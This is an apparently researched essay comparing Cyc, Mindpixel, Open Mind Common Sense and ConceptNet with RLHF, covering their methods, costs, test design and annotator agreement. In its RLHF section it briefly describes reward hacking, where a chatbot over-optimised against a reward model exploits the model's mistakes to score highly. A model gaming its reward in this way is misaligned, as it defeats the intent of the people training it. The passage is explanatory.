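# Crowdsourced commonsense projects as precursors of human-feedback training: Cyc, Mindpixel, Open Mind Common Sense and ConceptNet compared with RLHF

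## The four commonsense projects and the training method they are compared with

Commonsense knowledge is what people assume nearly everyone knows and so seldom say, for example that people sleep at night or that a mother is older than her child. Between 1984 and 2016, a few research projects tried to give computers this knowledge by collecting it from people, one statement or one judgement at a time. Cyc employed trained staff to write it in formal logic. Mindpixel and Open Mind Common Sense asked the public for it over the web, and ConceptNet turned the public's sentences into a network that other programs could use.

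The developers of today's chatbots also collect small contributions from large numbers of people. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge a model's answers, a second model learns to predict those judgements, and the developers then train the chatbot towards answers that the second model scores highly. Both RLHF and the older projects rely on many contributors, paid or unpaid, to supply something that a machine lacks. It is harder to settle whether the older projects were precursors of RLHF in any stronger sense, because the contributors supplied different things and the machines used them differently.

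### Why programs lacked common sense

The most highly regarded AI programs of the early 1980s were expert systems, collections of if-then rules that programmers wrote with the help of a specialist in some narrow field. They could be impressive within that field, but outside it they made mistakes that no child would make. In one stock example, a medical program is given a description of a rusty car with reddish spots and diagnoses measles. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, called such programs "brittle" in 1983 because they were hard to extend beyond their original scope and usually could not detect when a problem fell outside it.

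Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) started from McCarthy's complaint in *CYC*, the first published plan of the Cyc project. They argued that people fall back on more general knowledge when their expertise runs out, and that expert systems have none. This knowledge includes both the facts in an encyclopedia and the things an encyclopedia takes for granted, such as that an object cannot be in two places at once. They also counted everything a person knows about unrelated fields, which becomes useful through analogy, as when a baffled doctor thinks of a disease as an enemy to contain.

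One of their examples, which came from McCarthy, is a pair of sentences: "Napoleon died on St. Helena. Wellington was saddened." A reader immediately infers that Wellington outlived Napoleon and heard of his death, though the text states neither fact. To derive them, a program would need to store the knowledge that people must be alive and aware of an event to react to it, that news of famous people travels, that old enemies take an interest in each other, and much more about why people pass on news.

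*CYC* (Lenat, 1995) gives two reasons why a program could not simply learn common sense by reading. The first is that nobody writes it down. "You have to be awake to eat" appears in no textbook, not even one for children, since telling it to another person would be confusing or insulting. The second is that a program needs common sense before it can read properly. In "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence", "they" means the police, but replacing "feared" with "advocated" makes it mean the demonstrators, though the grammar is the same. Lenat held that statistics about which words occur together could not resolve such cases, and that machine learning ran into the same problem, because learning takes place at the edge of what one already knows. He proposed to "prime the pump" by having people write roughly a million axioms by hand. The program could then start to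 acquire the rest by reading, from the mid-1990s on.

Part of this argument now looks wrong, because language models that learn from large bodies of text handle the police sentence without trouble. Ordinary writing must therefore contain more common sense than Lenat supposed. But in 1984 there was no web to learn from, and no computer that could have made use of it, so it was reasonable to conclude that the knowledge had to come from asking people. The founders of Mindpixel and Open Mind Common Sense still thought so in 2000, and differed from Lenat mainly over which people to ask.

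### Cyc

Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, planned a project far too large for a professor and a few graduate students. Stanford Magazine traces his opportunity to 1982, when American companies including Motorola, Kodak and Hewlett-Packard, alarmed by Japan's plans for the computer industry, set up a research consortium called the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC). Lenat moved to MCC in Austin, Texas, in 1984 and started Cyc there with Mary Shepherd. Ten years later the project became a separate company, Cycorp, which relied on contracts with government agencies and private firms for income.

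Cyc's staff read ordinary text, asked themselves what the writer had expected the reader to know, and wrote that knowledge down in CycL, a logical language. Each entry is an assertion, a single statement stored in a knowledge base. Most assertions hold only by default and allow exceptions, such as "people love their children." *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) describes the staff checking every assertion by hand for correctness, generality, and the context in which it applies.

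Cyc's 1985 plan was modest compared with what followed. Lenat and his two colleagues would first encode one example of each of about 400 kinds of encyclopedia article, along with the common sense needed to understand it. A large group of lightly trained workers would then enter the rest of a one-volume desk encyclopedia, which had some 30,000 articles, most of them a paragraph long. At one paragraph per worker per day, this would take about 150 person-years and be finished within roughly a decade. In late 1985 the average new article still required dozens of new commonsense entries. The plan depended on the team's guess that this number would fall to about one entry for every ten articles after the first few thousand articles.

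By 1986 Lenat had raised the estimate steeply. He said completing Cyc would take at least 250,000 rules and 1,000 person-years, and probably twice that.

The commonly cited totals for the Cyc project are 2,000 person-years, $200 million and 30 million assertions. All three appear in *Cyc*, Yuxi Liu's (2025) history of the project, which Liu frames as an obituary, but they are not equally reliable.

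The person-years figure has the best support. Lenat and Marcus give the same figure, 2,000 over four decades, which fits their description of Cyc as a 50-person project. It also fits their statement that building the knowledge base took "a few million person-hours", since 2,000 person-years is about four million hours. But Lenat founded Cycorp and was counting his own company's work, and the earlier figures are not fully consistent. He put the effort between 1984 and 1995 at one "person-century", or 100 person-years, while press reports in 2001 gave 500. Both can be right only if nearly seventy people worked full time in the six years between, or if the two counts covered different things.

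The number of assertions is plausible too. There were about a million in 1995 and about 24.5 million in 2017, and Lenat and Marcus write of "tens of millions" in 2023. It is less clear how much one assertion contains. Liu reports a Cyc estimate that a single rule took about 80 minutes, from drawing out the knowledge to testing the result. At that speed, 30 million would have needed some 20,000 person-years, ten times the actual labour. So either the staff's software tools made entry ten times faster, or most of the assertions were much simpler than the rules behind that estimate. The second explanation is hard to reconcile with Lenat and Marcus's statement that almost all of them are general rules of thumb. Liu finds that the cost per assertion fell about sevenfold after 2015, and suspects that much of the later material was specialised business knowledge, which is easier to formalise because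 a customer has already written it down.

The $200 million cost is the weakest of the three figures. Liu pieced it together from scattered public statements. Reports from 2001 and 2002 gave $50 million for 500 person-years and $60 million for 600, which is $100,000 per person-year in both cases, and Liu finds the same ratio throughout the project's life. At that rate, 2,000 person-years cost $200 million. The total is probably the right order of magnitude, but it is an estimate rather than a figure from the company's accounts.

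The labour was at the upper end of Lenat's 1986 estimate, a respectable forecast for a forty-year project. The knowledge base grew to around a hundred times the estimated 250,000 rules, counting both rules and assertions. Cyc did not become a program that goes on to learn by itself, which was the purpose of the work. In March 2016 MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* presented Cyc as ready for commercial use in finding patients for clinical studies and spotting insider trading. In one case the system inferred from an old organisation chart that two people who had sat next to each other must know each other. Lenat, who died in 2023, spoke at the time of the "doneness" of Cyc.

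Liu concludes that there is still no evidence of general intelligence in Cyc, and that its builders' secrecy made the failure worse. Not everyone in the field has concluded that Cyc's goal was mistaken. In *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* (2025), Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues, a group of about thirty researchers, write that the aim of a comprehensive knowledge resource like Cyc persists.

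### Mindpixel, Open Mind Common Sense and ConceptNet

The two web projects began within weeks of each other, and Kushner (2008) tells their history together in *Like Minds*. Chris McKinstry was a self-taught Canadian programmer who worked as a telescope operator in Chile. In 1996 he announced on a newsgroup that he would gather simple factual propositions from people across the internet. He had already devised a test of machine intelligence to go with them. The machine answers only yes-or-no questions, such as "Is the Earth round?", and passes if it gets as many right as a person does. He thought Cyc was a decent start, but that its special language and trained staff had made the work needlessly expensive.

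The plan became Mindpixel in July 2000. Visitors to the site submitted statements that were either true or false and judged statements submitted by others. McKinstry rewarded them with shares in his company. He thought about a billion items would be enough for a functioning digital mind. When he closed the project in December 2005, it had between 1.4 and 1.5 million, or about 0.15 per cent of that. McKinstry meant to use the collection to train a neural network, a program that adjusts a large set of internal numbers until its outputs fit the examples it receives. By Kushner's account, he had no commercial partners and no applications.

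Open Mind Common Sense went public in September 2000. Its founders were Push Singh, a graduate student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), David Stork, a researcher in California, and others around Marvin Minsky, the AI pioneer who mentored Singh. Contributors typed statements in plain English, such as "every person is younger than their mother", and supplied more than 700,000 of them in a little over five years. Singh and McKinstry knew each other's work and argued about it in public. McKinstry hoped for a time to merge the two databases, but this never happened. In July 2002 he sent Singh a paper on language models as a possible way for machines to make sense of what both sites had gathered. Singh replied that statistical methods were still too weak and that large datasets helped, but "we're still missing the right learning component".

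McKinstry and Singh both died in early 2006.

Mindpixel had no successor, but Singh and Hugo Liu, also at MIT, had by then written software to turn the sentences of Open Mind Common Sense into ConceptNet. The software looks for common sentence patterns and reduces each match to two concepts joined by a labelled link, so "snow is cold" becomes *snow*, *has the property*, *cold*. The version they described in 2004 held about 1.6 million links. Later versions, under Robyn Speer and Catherine Havasi, also drew on dictionaries and other databases, and the 2016 release had about 21 million links.

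| Project | Founders | Dates | Method | Size | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyc | Douglas Lenat, with Mary Shepherd; first at MCC, then Cycorp | From July 1984 | Trained staff write rules in formal logic | About 30 million assertions; about 2,000 person-years; perhaps $200 million | On commercial offer in 2016; never reached self-directed learning |
| Mindpixel | Chris McKinstry | July 2000 to December 2005 | The public submits propositions and judges them true or false | 1.4 to 1.5 million items | Closed without a product |
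| Open Mind Common Sense | Push Singh, David Stork, Marvin Minsky and others | Collecting from September 2000 | The public types plain English sentences | More than 700,000 statements in just over five years | Sentences went into ConceptNet |
| ConceptNet | Hugo Liu and Push Singh; later Robyn Speer and Catherine Havasi | First described in 2004; version 5.5 in 2016 | Software extracts links between concepts, at first from Open Mind sentences | About 1.6 million links in 2004, 21 million in 2016 | A free resource for other programs |

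The sizes are hard to compare across rows because one Cyc assertion may be a general rule with variables and exceptions, while a Mindpixel item is a single proposition, such as whether fish have hair.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Neural networks eventually supplied the learning component that Singh lacked, but on a scale that was unavailable to him or McKinstry. A modern language model first learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. This stage, called pretraining, gives it fluent language and a great deal of factual and commonsense knowledge, but does not yet make it a useful assistant. A model that has only been pretrained may well follow the question "Why did my bread not rise?" with five more questions about bread, because web pages often contain lists of similar questions.

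RLHF is one way to train a model to answer requests. In its classic form, it starts with demonstrations. Developers recruit annotators, people who label or judge training data, and ask them to write good answers to sample requests. The model then trains on these answers until it imitates them reasonably well.

Writing answers is slow, so in the next stage the model produces two or more answers to the same request, and an annotator marks which is better. Each such choice is called a preference comparison. Suppose one answer about the bread gives dead yeast as the likely cause and explains how to test for it, while another gives a short history of baking. The annotator can choose between them without being skilled at baking or writing, and can judge many such pairs in the time it would take to write one good answer.

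Having a person judge every answer a model gives during training would be too expensive, so developers use the comparisons to train a reward model, a second neural network that predicts human judgements. It takes a request and an answer and returns a numerical score. A simple formula converts the difference between two answers' scores into the chance that a person would prefer the first. Once it predicts well enough, the reward model can replace the annotators in judging millions of answers that none of them has seen.

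In the final step, optimisation, the chatbot writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually add a penalty that keeps the chatbot close to its starting point. The reward model only approximates human judgement, and a chatbot trained too hard against it starts to produce answers that score highly because of the reward model's mistakes.

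Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed the modern form of the method in 2017, using simulated robots and video games, with people choosing between short clips of behaviour. In 2022, OpenAI applied the whole sequence to a language model to produce InstructGPT. Developers have since changed nearly every part of it. Some leave out the separate reward model, and many have AI systems supply some of the judgements, so human comparisons are now one of several inputs to training.

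A chatbot gets most of its common sense from pretraining on text that people wrote for other purposes. RLHF annotators mainly steer how it uses that knowledge. Contributors to Cyc, Mindpixel and Open Mind Common Sense were supposed to supply the knowledge itself.

### Value learning, and what "precursor" can mean

In AI safety research, value learning means getting a machine to learn what people want or think is right from evidence about them, instead of from hand-written rules. RLHF is a limited form of value learning in which the evidence is a set of choices between answers, and the reward model holds what the machine has learned from them. The reward model may not capture much of what people value, since an annotator who chooses between answers under a company's instructions reveals little about what he or she values in life.

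The commonsense projects had to describe what people want, although they were not attempts at value learning. Lenat and colleagues found in 1985 that they could not explain how the news of Napoleon's death reached Wellington without some account of why people are curious and why they like to seem important. So they wrote a tree of human goals entirely by hand, with survival and emotional well-being near the top, and curiosity, love and various dreads further down. Cyc used such knowledge to predict people's behavior. In an example from Lenat and Marcus, it infers that a person watching a daughter take her first step is probably smiling, from premises such as that people love their children and smile when something makes them happy. These inferences do not give Cyc a reason to make anybody happy. RLHF is roughly the opposite, in that it changes what a model tends to do but need not produce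 a readable statement of what people want.

The older projects had very different purposes from RLHF, so calling them its precursors could mean several things, each of which needs its own kind of evidence. The strongest claim is that people, data, software or ideas passed directly from the commonsense projects to the researchers who built RLHF. That claim requires evidence of a connection, such as citations, staff who moved from one to the other, or a dataset that both used, because coming first doesn't by itself establish influence.

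A claim of shared practice is weaker: it means only that both sides handled their contributors in the same way, for instance by including a question with a known answer to catch careless work. Comparing their procedures can support this claim, but a match doesn't show where the practice came from, because both sides may have borrowed it from psychology or survey research, or developed it independently.

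Calling the older projects precursors can also mean simply that they met the same problem earlier. Two honest contributors may disagree about whether a statement is true, just as two annotators may disagree about which answer is better, and anyone who collects judgements has to decide how to handle the disagreement. The older projects can be precursors in this sense even if the solutions have nothing in common and nobody at OpenAI had heard of Mindpixel.

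McKinstry's case shows how easily the senses are confused. He had members of the public judge one another's propositions and wanted to train a neural network on the results. This is close to what OpenAI and DeepMind did in 2017, but the similarity is not evidence that they got the idea from him.

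## What people are asked: formal rules, sentences, yes-or-no questions and comparisons

McKinstry's plan looks modern largely because he asked people for judgments, while Cyc and Open Mind mostly asked them for statements. The format of the task determines who can take part, how long each item takes, and how much work is left for the programmers.

### A rule in CycL

Cyc asked the most of its contributors. Cyc's *Rule*, an entry in the project's online glossary, contains this example:

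```
(implies
   (isa ?BIRD FlightlessBird)
   (behaviorIncapable ?BIRD Flying-FlappingWings doneBy))
```

The question mark shows that ?BIRD is a variable, so the rule applies to anything that could replace it. In English, the rule means that if something is a flightless bird, it cannot fly by flapping its wings.

To write this rule, a contributor has to know Cyc's term for flightless birds. The contributor also has to pick the right kind of flying, since a penguin can fly as a passenger in an aeroplane, and choose between "cannot" and "does not". The glossary entry has a second rule, which states that no flightless bird performs wing-flapping flight. That rule is about what happens, while the first is about what the bird is able to do. A program that had only the second rule could not conclude that a penguin is incapable of flight.

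Although this takes effort, one rule can cover many cases. Lenat (1995) gives the example that half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table. If the first part is written as a general rule about substances, it also covers clay, dough and candle wax.

The effort was expensive because Cycorp had to pay for it. The University of Mannheim lecture slides *Public Knowledge Graphs* (2025) put the cost of Cyc up to June 2017 at $120 million for 21 million axioms and rules, or just under $6 each. Liu's larger totals work out at just under $7 each.

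### Stories and templates

Singh and his colleagues considered using CycL for Open Mind Common Sense but decided against it because they could not expect ordinary visitors to learn a formal language and its huge vocabulary. They asked instead for English sentences that "even a child could understand" (Singh 2002, *The Public Acquisition of Commonsense Knowledge*).

The site had about 25 activities, each designed to draw out a different kind of knowledge. In one, contributors saw a two-sentence story: "Bob had a cold. Bob went to the doctor." They replied that Bob was feeling sick and wanted to feel better, that people with colds sneeze, that the doctor might have worn a white coat, and that a stethoscope is a piece of medical equipment. Some replies fill in what happened before or after the visit, and others are general facts about the world. A story helps because few people would think to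 mention that people with colds sneeze if they were only asked for a fact.

Contributors needed no training and spent a few seconds on each reply. By 2002, about 8,000 people had supplied about 400,000 pieces of knowledge, an average of 50 each.

Open Mind also used fill-in templates from the beginning, such as "A hammer is for ____" and "People want ____". The team found that these produced clearer sentences, which software could parse more easily. But Singh and his colleagues resisted using templates alone. They worried that they would collect only "a tiny slice" of what people could express, and that the templates would impose the designers' ideas of which knowledge mattered. When they sorted the collection into about 90 sentence patterns, a third of it fitted none of them.

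The software could not yet use that third, although it could be read as a success for free text, since it may contain knowledge that no designer would have thought to ask for. *Learning Common Sense Knowledge from User Interaction and Principal Component Analysis* (Speer, 2007) reports that ConceptNet then drew on just over 300,000 English sentences, less than half of the collection. Free writing had saved the contributors effort but left the programmers with a parsing problem, which they had not solved for the rest of the sentences.

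After this experience, the project moved towards templates. A 2002 evaluation of the first site recommended that a successor rely mainly on templates, let contributors check and organise one another's knowledge, and show people what the system was inferring from their answers. The team never built the second version as planned, but Speer and colleagues adopted these recommendations in a new site, Open Mind Commons. A sister project in Brazil accepted only completed templates, having seen the trouble with free text in English. Even Cycorp had built fill-in forms by 2005, including one for collecting the typical sizes of objects.

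Templates also made it easier to see when contributors agreed. The most repeated statement in the Portuguese collection, that people sleep when they are tired, came from 318 people. In the larger English collection, the most repeated statement was "Hockey is a sport", which came from 55. Havasi, Speer and Alonso suggest in *ConceptNet 3* that the templates may have made the Portuguese statements match more often. This is plausible because people who complete the same sentence have fewer ways to word the same thought.

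However, a count of repetitions also depends on how often the site shows people the same opening words. Speer found a related fault in the English counts. "Baseball is a sport" appeared to have been asserted independently 72 times, but the software had included times when the first site reused the sentence as a prompt for further questions, and the corrected count was 41.

### Yes-or-no propositions and the Minimum Intelligent Signal Test

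Mindpixel used even smaller items, yes-or-no questions such as "Is wood harder than diamond?", for which the stored answer is no. Contributors could answer in a second or two, but they couldn't say "usually" or explain what the answer depended on. McKinstry and two psychologists later tracked mouse movements while people answered questions of this kind, looking for hesitation that a yes or no doesn't show.

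In *Chris McKinstry Replies*, an interview from July 2000, McKinstry describes how he arrived at the yes-or-no format. He had written a chat program called Jackie for the 1995 Loebner Prize, a contest based on the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in a typed conversation. Jackie looked up each remark in a database and returned a stored reply. When the sponsor changed the rules so that the top award required sound and video as well as text, McKinstry withdrew in protest, pointing out that blind or deaf people would fail such a test. He argued that intelligence did not depend on how much information the channel could carry. One bit per answer was enough, he reasoned, because he could detect a person locked in a box by asking only yes-or-no questions.

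This became the Minimum Intelligent Signal Test, which he published in 1997. Łupkowski and Jurowska (2019), in *The Minimum Intelligent Signal Test (MIST)*, set out its procedure in four steps:

1. The testers gather a set of yes-or-no questions that people can answer, along with people's answers. About half should have the answer yes, so that a tendency to say yes does not help.
2. They put the questions to the machine in random order and record its replies. If they repeat the test, they shuffle the order again.
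3. A judge marks each reply as consistent or inconsistent with human intelligence. McKinstry thought a program could do this, since it only has to compare the reply with the stored human answer.
4. The score is the percentage of consistent replies, and it should be above 50 per cent, which is what guessing would produce.

McKinstry saw the Turing test as all-or-nothing, which made it useless to anyone trying to improve a weak program. A percentage score can show small gains if the test has enough questions. On 20 yes-or-no questions, a program that guesses will get about 10 right, so a score of 12 would mean little. On 1,000 questions, it will average 500 and has only about one chance in a thousand of reaching 550. A machine that scored 55 per cent on the longer test would be far from human, but it would almost certainly have learned something.

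McKinstry also wanted the score to guide machine learning. He told his interviewers that he would build a rigorous "fitness test" for researchers rather than try to write the algorithm for consciousness himself. Their systems would learn or evolve by "feeding back against this fitness test". Human judgements would thus provide the measure of a system's improvement, as the reward model does in RLHF. He had asked Marvin Minsky whether a neural network could learn to resemble a person from a database of such propositions. By McKinstry's account, Minsky replied that it could, but that the database would have to be enormous.

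McKinstry's test can only score a reply to a question whose answer is already in the database, so a machine could get full marks by memorising the list unless the testers held some questions back. A reward model can also score answers that no person has read, though sometimes wrongly.

McKinstry also expected his questions to be hard for machines. He took inspiration from Robert French, a cognitive scientist who had proposed asking for associations that people absorb from living in the world. In one of French's examples, people rate "Flugly" as a name for a glamorous Hollywood actress, for an accountant in a W. C. Fields film, and for a child's teddy bear. In 2001 the computer scientist Peter Turney showed that a program could rate the name without that experience. It used a web search engine to measure associations between words, and gave the name 1 out of 10 for the actress, 2 for the accountant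 and 10 for the bear. The same method got about 74 per cent on two sets of synonym questions from English tests for foreign learners. Łupkowski and Jurowska conclude that McKinstry's assumption about difficulty was at least problematic. Turney's result also came early enough for both web projects to have learned from it that ordinary text contained some of the knowledge they were asking people to type in.

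### Ranking a model's answers

OpenAI illustrated the annotators' task for InstructGPT with a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old and four answers to rank. The top-ranked answer begins by saying that people went to the moon, and the second-ranked one begins by defining the moon as a natural satellite. The other two, which tie for last, only continue with similar requests, to explain gravity and to explain war.

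The annotators for InstructGPT ranked between four and nine answers at a time. A ranking gives a comparison for every pair of answers, so four answers give six comparisons and nine give 36. This is an efficient way to collect judgements, because the annotator reads each answer once and the developers can use it in up to eight comparisons.

An RLHF annotator needs no formal language and does not have to write sentences, but the work is slower than answering Mindpixel's yes-or-no questions. Nine answers may total thousands of words, and they can differ in accuracy, length, tone and safety. The annotator has to weigh all these qualities to produce a single ranking, and nobody can recover the reasons from that ranking.

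Unlike a Mindpixel verdict, a ranking also doesn't show whether an answer is right. A contributor who answered no to "Is air solid?" recorded that a claim was false. An annotator who prefers one answer to another may think both are excellent or both are wrong, and the recorded preference is the same either way. Developers who want to know whether an answer is good enough to show to a user have to ask for that separately.

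### Choosing the next question

Open Mind's first site did not use the knowledge it already contained when prompting contributors for more. Timothy Chklovski, a doctoral student at MIT, tried to change this with Learner, a program he loaded with part of Open Mind's collection. Chklovski (2003) calls Learner's method cumulative analogy in *Using Analogy to Acquire Commonsense Knowledge from Human Contributors*.

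Suppose the topic is newspapers. Learner lists the properties it has stored for newspapers, then searches for other topics that share many of them and finds books and magazines. Next it looks for properties stored for these similar topics but not yet for newspapers. Books and magazines both contain information, so Learner asks a contributor whether newspapers do too. The case for asking about a property is stronger when more of the similar topics share it, which limits the effect of a single misleading resemblance.

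Chklovski compared these analogy-based questions with ones that the program made by borrowing properties from randomly chosen topics. Contributors answered yes to 45 per cent of the analogy-based questions and no to 28 per cent, and marked 13 per cent as nonsense. For the random questions, they answered yes to 8 per cent and no to 60 per cent, and marked 26 per cent as nonsense. The low share of yes answers to the random questions shows that contributors were not agreeing with everything, which a question beginning "Do newspapers..." might have encouraged.

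Contributors' rejections were also useful. When Learner suggested that dogs purr when stroked and that salt becomes ice when frozen, contributors corrected it. Few people would think to volunteer that dogs do not purr, so questions like these collect negative knowledge that an open request for facts would miss.

Open Mind Commons brought the method into the main project. When a visitor looked up "ocean", the site showed existing statements about it and a queue of questions about what might be missing. Some were yes-or-no questions based on analogies. Others were fill-in-the-blank questions, such as "You would find ____ in the ocean", which the site asked when it had fewer facts of some type about the ocean than about similar things. Havasi and colleagues hoped the questions would also show contributors that the system was learning from them.

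The program measures the similarity behind these questions by counting the properties two concepts share and subtracting the number on which they explicitly differ. Comparing every pair of concepts this way was too slow for a website, so Speer instead used a statistical method that reduces the network to its main dimensions of variation. In a survey, people rated 68.9 per cent of the resulting inferences as generally or occasionally true, compared with 80.8 per cent of the statements that people had contributed. The inferences were accurate enough to be worth asking people about, but not accurate enough to store without checking.

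In RLHF, too, the machine supplies much of the material for the next question, because the model writes the answers that people compare. Developers often collect new comparisons as the model improves. The answers usually differ because the model chooses its words partly at random or because they come from different versions of it, so nobody has to find a gap before asking for a comparison.

Developers can still choose which pairs to show. In their 2017 experiments, the OpenAI and DeepMind researchers trained several reward models on the same judgements and chose the pairs on which those models disagreed most. They wanted people to spend their time on the pairs whose answers were least predictable. On some tasks, this method did worse than picking pairs at random.

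Learner's questions had a similar advantage, although Chklovski generated them differently, by analogy. Of the people who gave a plain yes or no, about 62 per cent said yes to the analogy questions, compared with 12 per cent for random ones. A reply provides the most information when yes and no are equally likely, and the analogy questions came much closer to that. A yes to a question about newspapers adds one readable fact to the database, whereas a preference between two answers changes the reward model's internal numbers and so may shift its scores for answers on quite different subjects.

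### Answering a question and judging an answer

Mindpixel's contributors mostly answered yes-or-no questions about the world, such as whether pizza is a food for humans, whereas RLHF annotators judge what a machine has said about the world. Łupkowski and Jurowska used 50 questions from McKinstry's collection to test whether that difference matters.

The researchers removed questions with obscenities or serious grammatical errors and kept the rest, from "Are most cats furry?" to "Is war better than peace?" One group of 137 people answered yes or no. Another group of 126 saw the same questions with the stored answers already filled in. The researchers told this group that a computer program had produced the answers and asked them to rate each one from 1 (strongly agree) to 5 (strongly disagree). The judges could also leave comments.

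Łupkowski and Jurowska measured agreement within each group by kappa, a statistic that corrects for chance. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is the level expected by chance. Kappa was 0.79 among the people answering and 0.05 among the judges. The researchers had expected high agreement in both groups. They concluded that McKinstry's questions are easy to answer, as he claimed, but that evaluating the answers is harder than he supposed.

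Much of the apparent contrast may come from how kappa is calculated. The version they used, Fleiss' kappa, treats the points on a scale as unrelated categories, so a 1 and a 2 count as disagreement just as a 1 and a 5 do. If half of the judges had ticked 1 for everything and the other half had ticked 2, nobody would have disputed any answer, but kappa would have been about zero.

A second problem would remain even if the judges had only been able to approve or reject. The 50 questions divide evenly into 25 with the answer yes and 25 with the answer no, so two people answering at random would match about half the time. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance as a share of the most there could be:

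kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If chance agreement is 50 per cent, a kappa of 0.79 means that two participants gave the same answer about 90 per cent of the time. That would happen if each person gave the expected answer to about 94 per cent of the questions and made random errors on the rest.

Equally reliable judges might instead see answers that are nearly all correct, approve 94 per cent of them and reject the rest by random slips. Two such judges would also agree about 90 per cent of the time. But because almost every verdict is an approval, two people who approved 94 per cent of the answers without reading them would agree just as often, so kappa is zero. In practice, people's errors would cluster on the harder questions and raise kappa somewhat, but the example shows that equally careful people with the same opinions could produce something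 close to both published results.

The two groups also differed. Women made up 83 per cent of the judges and 40 per cent of the people answering, a gap far too large for random assignment to explain. The judges were older, with an average age of 38 against 29, and fewer of them had a degree. These differences could matter for questions about SETI, the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, which several judges had not heard of, but they probably matter little for "Does 1 plus 1 equal 3?"

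The judges' comments are more persuasive than the kappas. When the program answered yes to "Is Napoleon dead?", some judges objected that someone else called Napoleon might be alive, that Napoleon lives on in history, or that a roommate had a cat of that name. Others wrote "It depends" about whether people sometimes lie. Łupkowski and Jurowska think that people who have to evaluate an answer begin to analyse the question and become more critical. This is plausible, because a person answering the question takes "Napoleon" in the obvious sense, while a person checking a machine's answer may look for a sense in which it is wrong. However, only the judges were invited to comment, and the people answering might have raised similar objections if asked.

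RLHF annotators, like the judges, check a machine's answers. If checking makes people look for exceptions, annotators could penalise plain answers they would accept from a friend and favour heavily qualified ones. The 2019 study raises that possibility but doesn't test it. A proper test would randomly assign people to answer or judge, give both groups two options, and make half of the machine's answers wrong.

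A firmer lesson from the study is that when people approve or reject one answer at a time, their measured agreement (kappa) can fall simply because the model has improved and most of its answers are now good. Comparisons are less prone to this problem because developers can shuffle which answer appears first. Each position then wins about half the time, so chance agreement stays near 50 per cent however good the answers are. If kappa falls in these comparisons, the more likely reason is that people disagree about which answer is better or can barely tell the two apart.

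### Ratings, rubrics and written critiques

Some developers ask annotators to rate each answer instead of comparing answers, often with separate scores for qualities such as accuracy and helpfulness. Unlike a ranking, ratings let an annotator mark both answers as poor. But they have the same problem as the judges' five-point scale, since one person's 4 may be another's 5. Comparisons avoid this because a strict annotator and a lenient one can still put two answers in the same order. Developers can also combine the formats. For Llama 2, in 2023, Meta's annotators chose the better of two answers and then marked how much better it was.

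A rubric breaks the judgement into a list of criteria. For the question about bread that failed to rise, the criteria might be that the answer mentions dead yeast, explains how to test for it, and doesn't blame the oven without evidence. In HealthBench, OpenAI's 2025 test of medical answers, physicians wrote the criteria and a model checked each answer against them. People therefore put much of their effort into specifying in advance what a good answer contains, rather than judging answers. This division of labour is closer to Cyc's than to Mindpixel's, because experts write explicit conditions for a machine to apply, although they can now write them in English. Rubrics also share a weakness with Open Mind's templates, because an answer gets no credit for a merit that nobody thought to list.

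Written critiques put the fewest limits on the contributor. An annotator can explain that an answer is correct but would frighten a patient, which neither a ranking nor a score would convey. In 2002 Singh's team had to set aside a third of what people wrote because it matched no pattern. Free text no longer has to fit a template for a machine to use it, because a language model can revise an answer based on a written critique. Writing a useful critique still takes an annotator longer than choosing between two answers, and it is much harder to check whether two critiques agree than whether two choices do.

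## Who contributes, and what they get for it

A visitor to a website may answer a yes-or-no question out of curiosity, but few people would write rules in CycL or rank nine long answers without a reward. The rewards a project offers therefore limit the work it can ask for. *A Survey of Incentives and Mechanism Design for Human Computation Systems* (Liu and Miao, 2016) notes that rewards affect whether people take part and how much effort they make. Rewards also affect what people contribute, since people tend to supply whatever earns the reward, even when the project needs something else.

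### Salaries at Cyc

Cyc paid its contributors salaries, which got them to do work that was often difficult, dull or both. But the knowledge base could grow only as fast as the payroll allowed. By mid-2004, after twenty years, it held a little over 2.2 million assertions. In *Knowledge Begets Knowledge*, Witbrock, Matuszek and colleagues acknowledge that comprehensive common sense would take substantially more, and that Cycorp needed a cheaper way to get it.

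Rules took the most labour to produce. In trials for DARPA, the US military research agency, human experts wrote about three an hour. When software proposed the rules instead, a reviewer could judge about twenty an hour. Of these, 7.5 per cent were correct and another 35 per cent needed only minor editing, so an hour of reviewing gave eight or nine usable rules. RLHF developers similarly save labour by asking annotators to judge answers instead of writing them.

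People with little training, some of them volunteers, entered simple facts even faster, averaging 96 assertions an hour as they filled in forms about terrorist attacks around the world. At that rate, the half a million assertions they entered would have taken about 5,200 hours, or less than three years of full-time work for one person. But the same paper later reports that this effort produced only "tens of thousands of useful assertions", along with many incorrect ones. If both counts cover the same work, fewer than one assertion in five was useful.

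Cycorp also learned which tasks people might do without pay. Participants found it dull to enter the typical sizes of objects, but they enjoyed picking out which products a café sells, or which ingredients a food contains, from a list that software had gathered from web pages. In the second task, they reviewed 609 suggestions an hour and accepted 414. Witbrock and colleagues did not measure enjoyment, and they note that the tasks differed in several ways, including whether people filled in a blank or chose from a list. Still, the difference matters to anyone who hopes to replace employees with volunteers, because volunteers can leave when a task bores them. Cycorp designed its tools for eventual use by thousands of untrained volunteers, but at that point it had released only one tool to a small number of them.

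Relying on employees also narrowed the range of people whose common sense went into Cyc. *Improving Human-Computer Interaction by Developing Culture-sensitive Applications based on Common Sense Knowledge* (2010), which describes Open Mind's sister project in Brazil, questions whether Cyc's contents represent common sense, since knowledge engineers judged what to store. The Brazilian project required contributors to register so that it could link each statement to the contributor's profile.

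### Volunteers at Open Mind Common Sense

Open Mind did not pay its contributors. When Singh announced the site in 2000, he invited people to "teach our computer some of the things all us humans know". Their reward was the satisfaction of teaching, which depends on seeing the computer learn. Contributors complained that the first site gave them no interesting feedback. They typed a sentence and the site stored it, but they saw nothing change.

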